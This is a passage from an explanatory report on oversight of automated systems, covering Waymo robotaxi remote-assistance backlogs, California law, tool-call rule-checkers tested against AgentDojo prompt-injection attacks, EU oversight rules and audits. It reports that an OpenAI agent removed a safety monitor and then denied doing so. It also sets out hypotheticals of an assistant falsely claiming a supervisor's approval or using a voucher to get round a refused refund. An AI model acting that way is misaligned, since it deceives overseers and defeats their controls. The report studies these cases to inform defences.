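A helper may need longer to judge a dark, crowded junction. If the time per answer doubles to 60 seconds, the helpers can answer only 70 questions a minute. The wait for a free helper becomes more than six times as long, at about 14 minutes, and about 600 of the 800 cars are stopped. The queue stops growing only because most of the affected cars are already in it and can't ask anything new.

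Long stops were less frequent on the real evening than in either version of the example. Both versions would produce more than 1,593 stops of over two minutes within an hour, while Waymo counted 1,593 over eleven hours. Its cars probably requested help less often than the example assumes, and the 829 cars were not all in the area at the same time.

On a normal day, 70 helpers should be more than enough. If 3,000 cars request help independently, the number of busy helpers will usually be within about 10 of the average of 25 and will practically never reach 70. But a blackout gives every car in the area the same reason to request help at the same time, so average demand on normal days is almost no guide to how many helpers the company would need. To avoid a lasting queue in the example, it would need about 91 if answers take 30 seconds and about 170 if they take 60.

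The delay also spreads to other cities. If helpers take questions in order of arrival, a car in Phoenix, where the traffic lights work, waits as long as a car in San Francisco.

### Where a car should wait

A driverless vehicle that cannot continue its trip should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. People disagree about how good that state has to be. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith argues that the engineering standard that defines the term should set a minimum for it. Smith has pressed for this for four years.

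The standard, SAE J3016, also sorts automated vehicles into levels. A level 3 car can rely on a person to take over, but a level 4 car must manage without one. Smith reasons that a car waiting for remote help qualifies as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, it is arguably only level 3.

If no minimum is set, stopping in the road can count as success. The California Highway Patrol describes the minimal risk condition of a level 3 car as a slow stop in the traffic lane with the hazard lights on. That may be the best choice for a single car with a sudden fault, but it works badly when dozens of cars do it on the same streets.

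A car approaching a dark traffic light could do better by asking before it reaches the junction and pulling over if no answer comes. Or it could send its question with a deadline and follow a default once the deadline passes, as in the draft protocol by Shahid and colleagues. The right default depends on which mistake would be worse. At a dark light, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross once the way is clear, but at a school bus it should stay where it is.

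Smith wrote soon after the outage, before much was known, and offered three possible explanations as speculation.

| Smith's suggestion | What later evidence indicates |
|---|---|
| The power cut also took down wireless networks, so the cars could not receive help. | This is unlikely to be the main cause. Waymo reports slow answers, not lost contact, and most stopped cars later drove on. |
| Helpers could reach the cars, but the cars rejected their advice. | Neither Waymo's statement nor its filing mentions this. |
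| Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many, so delays spiralled. | Waymo confirms that there was a backlog. It hasn't said whether poor sorting made the backlog worse. |

Smith later added Waymo's explanation to the article.

According to the article, some robotaxis were also blocking others. Suppose five are lined up at a dark junction and a helper answers the fifth one first. That car still can't move, and by the time the road clears it may have to ask again. Helpers need to see the whole line and start at the front.

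Before the blackout, Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that account for overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had also recommended "break-the-glass" plans for emergencies.

### Fewer questions or more helpers

The queue example can compare some possible remedies. The table assumes that each answer takes 60 seconds, unless it says otherwise.

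| Change | Wait for a free helper | Affected cars standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes | 600 of 800 |
| Twice as many helpers | 1.6 minutes | 275 of 800 |
| Answers take 30 seconds | 2 minutes | 275 of 800 |
| Half as many cars in the blackout area | 5 minutes | 215 of 400 |
| Affected cars drive for 25 minutes between questions, not 5 | Almost none | 30 of 800 |

The most effective remedy is for cars to ask for help less often. Waymo does this by sending its cars information about power cuts, and it can now mark a region as blacked out. An alert also warns staff when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said that in a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

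This would probably have prevented much of the December backlog, since Waymo had hours to mark the area. But it removes a check. If the software misjudges some kind of dark junction, every car may now make the same mistake there, and no helper will be looking. Waymo could have helpers review a small random sample of crossings to detect this. The remedy also covers only the causes Waymo has thought of.

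More staff would help whatever the cause, but a company that needs 25 helpers on most days would have to keep well over 100 ready for a bad evening. The reserves would also get little practice, which is the problem Bainbridge described. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the hearing, said Waymo needs to expand its staff and be able to add many more in an emergency. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors when it would have more capacity.

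The company did say that it had created a kind of triage system, according to SFCTA. Triage can put a car that is blocking an ambulance ahead of one in a quiet side street, though it doesn't shorten the queue. The company must know which cars are urgent, and emergency crews often find out first, so they need to be able to reach the company by phone.

The California Legislature has addressed that part of the problem with *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), known as AB 1777, which took effect on 1 July 2026. Companies must answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, and each car must have a voice link that connects nearby officials to a remote operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.

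A 53-minute hold would now break the law. But the 30-second limit applies only to calls from officials, not to questions from cars, so a car at a dark traffic light may still wait any length of time for an answer. The law also sets no deadline for moving the car once someone answers an official's call.

A company could even meet the limit by taking helpers away from the cars. SFCTA reports that the surge in requests slowed both the hotline and the answers to cars, which suggests that the two shared staff or systems. In the example with 30-second answers, moving 10 of the 70 helpers to the hotline would raise the number of standing cars from about 275 to about 370.

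AB 1777 also lets officials declare an area off limits through emergency geofencing. Within two minutes, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This should work well around a burning building, but in a blackout covering a third of a city, cars would have to cross many intersections without working traffic lights to get out, and might send a request for help at each one.

New state rules require companies to report immobilised vehicles. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. At least 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops in December would not qualify, however long the cars blocked the road.

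The Department of Motor Vehicles can now also order a company to run fewer cars. In August 2023, before it had this power, it persuaded the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet after cars froze at intersections and blocked emergency responders. A smaller fleet sends fewer requests for help, as the table shows, but it also provides fewer rides on normal days.

### Fireworks and floods

On 4 July 2026, three days after AB 1777 took effect, Waymo's cars got stuck around San Francisco's fireworks display. More than 30 blocked the only parking area for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). By the end of the show, others had stopped in traffic lanes, and city shuttle buses could not get through. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of cars were stranded and that crews had to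 tow some that ran out of power.

Waymo was not the only cause of the gridlock. Barmann (2026), in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*, points out that more people came than the city expected, many of them by car. Uber's letter to the city blamed Waymo for a few key obstructions, but Uber competes with Waymo for passengers.

KQED didn't report whether the cars asked for help or how long they waited for it, so a shortage of helpers may have played a part. But a shortage can't explain everything, because a helper can't remotely recharge a flat battery or free a car surrounded by people and vehicles. Data on power cuts wouldn't have helped either.

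Keeping most of the cars away would have helped more, and the city and Waymo knew the date in advance. Officials might have used geofencing once the streets jammed, but by then the cars inside could not easily have left. In a letter to the state, Mayor Lurie asked that companies prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before deploying vehicles. Such a test would have to include a plan for cars that run low on charge while stuck.

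On 18 November 2026, a storm flooded parts of the city. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* lists another car disabled elsewhere in the city. It says Waymo had tracked the storm, reduced its fleet beforehand and paused the service at about 11 a.m.

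These accounts don't show whether limits on remote assistance kept the cars stuck, but a long queue for help seems less likely than in December. They describe several stuck cars, not hundreds, and Waymo had already taken some of its fleet off the road. A helper might have found the Oak Street car a way around the water, but might also have been unable to judge the water's depth from the car's camera images alone.

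Waymo paused its service before the next storm. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to this because forecasters expected heavy rain and unusually high tides. A pause would have prevented most of the trouble in all three cases, and it doesn't depend on any car detecting its own uncertainty. But it requires advance warning, which is possible for a storm or a fireworks show but not for a substation fire. It also leaves passengers without a ride when they may need one most. That matters little while robotaxis are one option among many, but it would matter a great deal in a city that relied on them.

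### When a whole fleet stops in Wuhan

Baidu, a Chinese technology company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of its cars stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some passengers were stuck for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reports that China then suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles.

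Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). That could mean that the cars lost contact with Baidu, that they received a faulty update, or something else. It doesn't indicate that the cars had asked questions and were waiting for answers, so the outage does not count as a second example of too many vehicles asking for help at once.

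The Wuhan incident shows what can happen when a fleet has no good way to stop. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the cars did not pull over, and some stopped in the middle lane of a ring road with traffic passing on both sides. If the cars had lost contact with Baidu, remote helpers could not have moved them, however many there were. Each car would have needed to find a safe place and drive there using only its own sensors and stored map.

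## Laws, company rules and audits: what they require and what reviews found

Phone records can show whether a robotaxi company answered an official's call within California's 30-second limit. It is harder to check whether an AI agent followed its instructions, or whether the person who approved a decision had considered it. Software can do some of this checking before an action happens. Laws, developers' written rules and audits cover more, but they depend on people and models behaving as expected.

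### What a rule-checker does

A rule-checker reviews an agent's tool calls before they run. When the online shop's assistant tries to pay a refund, it sends the checker the name of the payment tool and details such as the order number and the amount. The checker compares these with written rules, then allows the payment, refuses it or sends it to a person.

Suppose the shop has two rules. The assistant must not refund more than the customer paid, and it needs a supervisor's approval to give a refund for damage reported after thirty days. A customer whose faulty lamp blew a fuse asks for £35 towards an electrician's bill. Neither rule covers this, so the outcome depends on a default that someone chose in advance.

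| Default when no rule applies | What happens | The risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The assistant pays £35. | Anyone with a plausible bill gets money until the shop adds a rule. |
| Refuse | The assistant turns the customer away. | A fair claim fails, and nobody with authority hears of it. |
| Send to a person | A supervisor decides. | The supervisor receives every unusual request. |

A similar gap exists when a rule does apply but the checker lacks a fact. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a checker in which a prohibition lets an action through if the fact is missing, while a requirement blocks it. For example, a person would read "never refund claims made after thirty days" and "refund only claims made within thirty days" as the same rule. But if the courier never recorded a delivery date, the checker can't tell whether the claim is late, so it would allow the payment under the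 first wording and block it under the second.

The agent may also describe its action wrongly. Suppose the assistant requests the £90 refund for the customer who was in hospital and falsely adds that a supervisor has approved it. A checker that relies on this description would allow the payment. NOMOS ignores the agent's claims and takes facts only from real tool results and the user's messages. A shop's checker built this way would search the supervisors' records, find no approval and block the refund. It should also ignore a customer's claim that the supervisor agreed.

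Checking the facts doesn't help if the rule covers only one action and the assistant takes an equivalent one. A rule about refunds, for example, won't apply if the assistant uses a different tool to send the customer a £90 goodwill voucher, unless the rule covers every way of giving a customer money.

### Wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed

NOMOS uses a language model once, to turn a written policy into rules, which ordinary code then applies. Yu and colleagues tested it in the customer-service simulations of τ²-bench, with a small open model as the agent. Without NOMOS, 234 of the agent's 353 changes to airline records (66 per cent) broke the policy, compared with 3 of 116 with it. The number of changes that followed the policy fell only slightly, from 119 to 113, so NOMOS removed mostly changes that broke it. In retail, violations fell from 31 to 7 per cent. The 66 per cent figure depends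 on a strict reading of the rule about customers' consent, and a more lenient reading lowers it to 37 per cent.

They also used AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads while working for a user. The table gives the results for banking. Progent, the other checker, has a language model write new rules for each request.

| Checker | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
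|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 79.2% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% |

There were only 16 ordinary tasks, so chance could explain both the apparent drop in completed work with NOMOS and its lead over Progent on that measure.

In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The rules allow payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before. NOMOS refused to pay an account number that an attacker had planted in the file, but it also refused the genuine payment, because that account number also appeared only in the file. The user could probably tell the two apart, so a checker that can ask the user, as well as allow or refuse a payment, should ask. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent sent the money to somebody the user had paid before, which the rules permit.

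Stricter rules can interfere much more with ordinary work. In AgentDojo's tests with the workplace chat service Slack, one repair to the rules cut successful attacks from 15 in 105 to none, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 57 to 14 per cent.

General-purpose checks miss more attacks and raise more false alarms than checks fitted to a particular policy. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded AgentDojo runs in which general-purpose monitors flagged 70.1 per cent of successful attacks and 29.3 per cent of harmless runs. If one run in a hundred were an attack, a person who received every flag would see about 41 false alarms for each real one, and would probably learn to dismiss them, as programmers do with permission prompts.

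A checker also enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. One telecoms policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should request it. When Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations, the rule blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones. Another draft rule blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer. Automatic tests found structural faults like this one in 37 per cent of the draft airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail ones. The tests can't detect a structurally sound rule that misstates the policy, so the shop would also need to replay recorded conversations. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly notes that a checker's consistency doesn't prove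 that its policy is complete.

Blocking forbidden actions can help an agent finish its work. Yu and colleagues report in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) that four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on airline tasks from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. A forbidden change to a booking can ruin the rest of a task, so blocking it gives the agent another chance. *PolicyGuide* (2026) removes the unauthorised action, then uses a second language model to guide the agent back to a permitted step.

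A language model that reads the whole conversation might also identify the electrician's bill as needing a supervisor's attention, but this takes time. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt one such checker, it made simulations 74 per cent longer on average. *Think Before You Act* (2026) combines a model's probability that an action is acceptable with fixed checks of the facts. The shop could send a case to a person whenever that probability fell in a middle range, though the probability would have to be well calibrated.

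### When the law requires a person

European law requires human involvement in some decisions, no matter how confident the AI is. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A shop's automatic refusal to refund a lamp would probably not have a significant enough effect.

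Such decisions are lawful if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

The EU's restriction applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a bank can't avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm" after every automatic refusal. The review must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

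Article 14 of the EU's AI Act puts the duty on the design of the system. It covers "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit. The developer must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. They must be able to:

- understand its limits and watch for faults
- interpret its output correctly
- stay aware of automation bias
- disregard or reverse its output
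- stop it safely

The Act's Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as by matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities. The second check adds less if both people see the same blurred picture.

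Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU postponed the compliance date for the Act's listed high-risk uses in 2026 by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but did not change the oversight duties. The date for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover is now August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time.

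### Can people do what the law assumes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviews 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. The policies permit risky algorithms as long as a person has some control over the final decision. This protects the public only if that person can recognise and correct the algorithm's mistakes, and Green concludes from the research that people generally can't. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt without fixing it. When the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

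Article 14 mentions automation bias, but requiring people to be aware of a bias doesn't remove it, as the trial with AI-trained doctors showed. The Article also sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) describes human review in name only at an American health insurer. Cigna's software compared each claim with a list of the tests and procedures the company would pay for with a given diagnosis. It sent the mismatches to company doctors, who signed the refusals. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna objected that the process speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests and doesn't deny anyone care, because it takes place after the treatment.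 This objection is about how much harm the refusals did and doesn't show that a doctor considered each claim.

Other evidence counts against Green's view that people can't do the job. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A program gave them a risk score for each report, and a technical fault made some scores wrong for a time. The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's permission. They didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. Cigna's doctors could have opened the patient's file, but the process let them sign without doing so. The contrast suggests that oversight depends heavily on reviewers having independent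 information and time to use it.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that people in automated systems serve purposes besides correcting errors, such as treating the person affected with dignity or being responsible for the outcome. A rejected loan applicant may reasonably want a person to hear the case even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This justifies Article 22's right to contest a decision, but it doesn't justify having a clerk approve the software's decision with a click the applicant never sees.

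Green proposes that an agency first show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, rather than simply remove the human and let the algorithm decide. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Agencies can realistically produce this evidence, because they can test their reviewers with planted errors. Most of Green's criticism would not apply to an agency that did this and published the results, but neither Article 14 nor Article 22 explicitly requires it to do so.

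### What developers tell their models about stopping

Developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. In one of its examples, an agent pays bills automatically but should ask first if the bank details have changed, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). NOMOS could only refuse in a nearly identical case.

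Under a new section on human oversight, models should make their mistakes and risks visible and should not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Mowshowitz (2026), who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also found a new instruction not to get round a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Another new instruction is to treat the side effects of actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. Otherwise, a model that mistook a live system for a simulation might delete something without asking first.

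Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The example of the changed bank details is arguably one of them, since such a change is a familiar sign of fraud. A harder case for the agent would be a bill that has doubled while the bank details stayed the same.

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code to guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, human control ranks above finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

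Suppose the rule-checker has refused the £90 refund, the supervisor is away and the assistant could still send the customer a voucher. Under Microsoft's draft, an assistant that judged the voucher to be a workaround would have to report that it couldn't complete the task. OpenAI's ban on indirect action leads to the same result, though its Spec puts more emphasis on asking for clarification or offering a safer alternative, such as a place in the supervisor's queue.

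Under either document, it is hard to tell a workaround from an acceptable alternative. The voucher defeats the purpose of the approval rule if the shop wants to limit how much money it gives away, but it may be a sensible solution if the rule exists only because card refunds are hard to reverse. An assistant that doesn't know the reason for a rule should ask somebody who does.

These documents record what the companies intend, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A week before publishing the Spec, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. When Microsoft published its draft, it had not yet used the document in training. Experiments that leave out necessary facts or make a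 task impossible are better evidence of whether a model will stop.

### What an audit can recover

An auditor who examines the shop's January refunds in March can recover a good deal, provided that the shop kept the right records.

| The auditor's question | Record needed | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did a supervisor approve each late refund? | Payment and approval logs | Whether the supervisor read the case |
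| Did the checker apply the rules correctly? | A dated copy of the rules, and the facts the checker used | Whether those facts were true |
| Was a refusal fair? | The customer's messages and photographs | Anything the assistant never asked about |
| Did the assistant fail to escalate a case? | A sample of the cases it decided alone | Rare mistakes outside the sample |

The payment system or the checker should write these records, not the agent. An auditor who relied on the OpenAI agent's account would have concluded that the safety monitor was still in place. Records also don't show which people gave up. A customer who closed the chat after a wrong refusal may appear in the log as a resolved case.

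Six US companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed in 2026 to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. New York City already requires audits for a narrower use of AI. Its Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

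The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software. The audit also doesn't examine whether recruiters question the ranking.

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because its score outweighs every other criterion. Each employer decides for itself whether that is so, and can conclude that its recruiters make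 the final decision and publish nothing. Outsiders can't tell such an employer from one that uses no such software or one that ignores the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The exemption also fits Green's argument, because the supposed presence of a human decision-maker removes the duty to test the software.

New York City's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies for *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) and found at least 17 possible violations.
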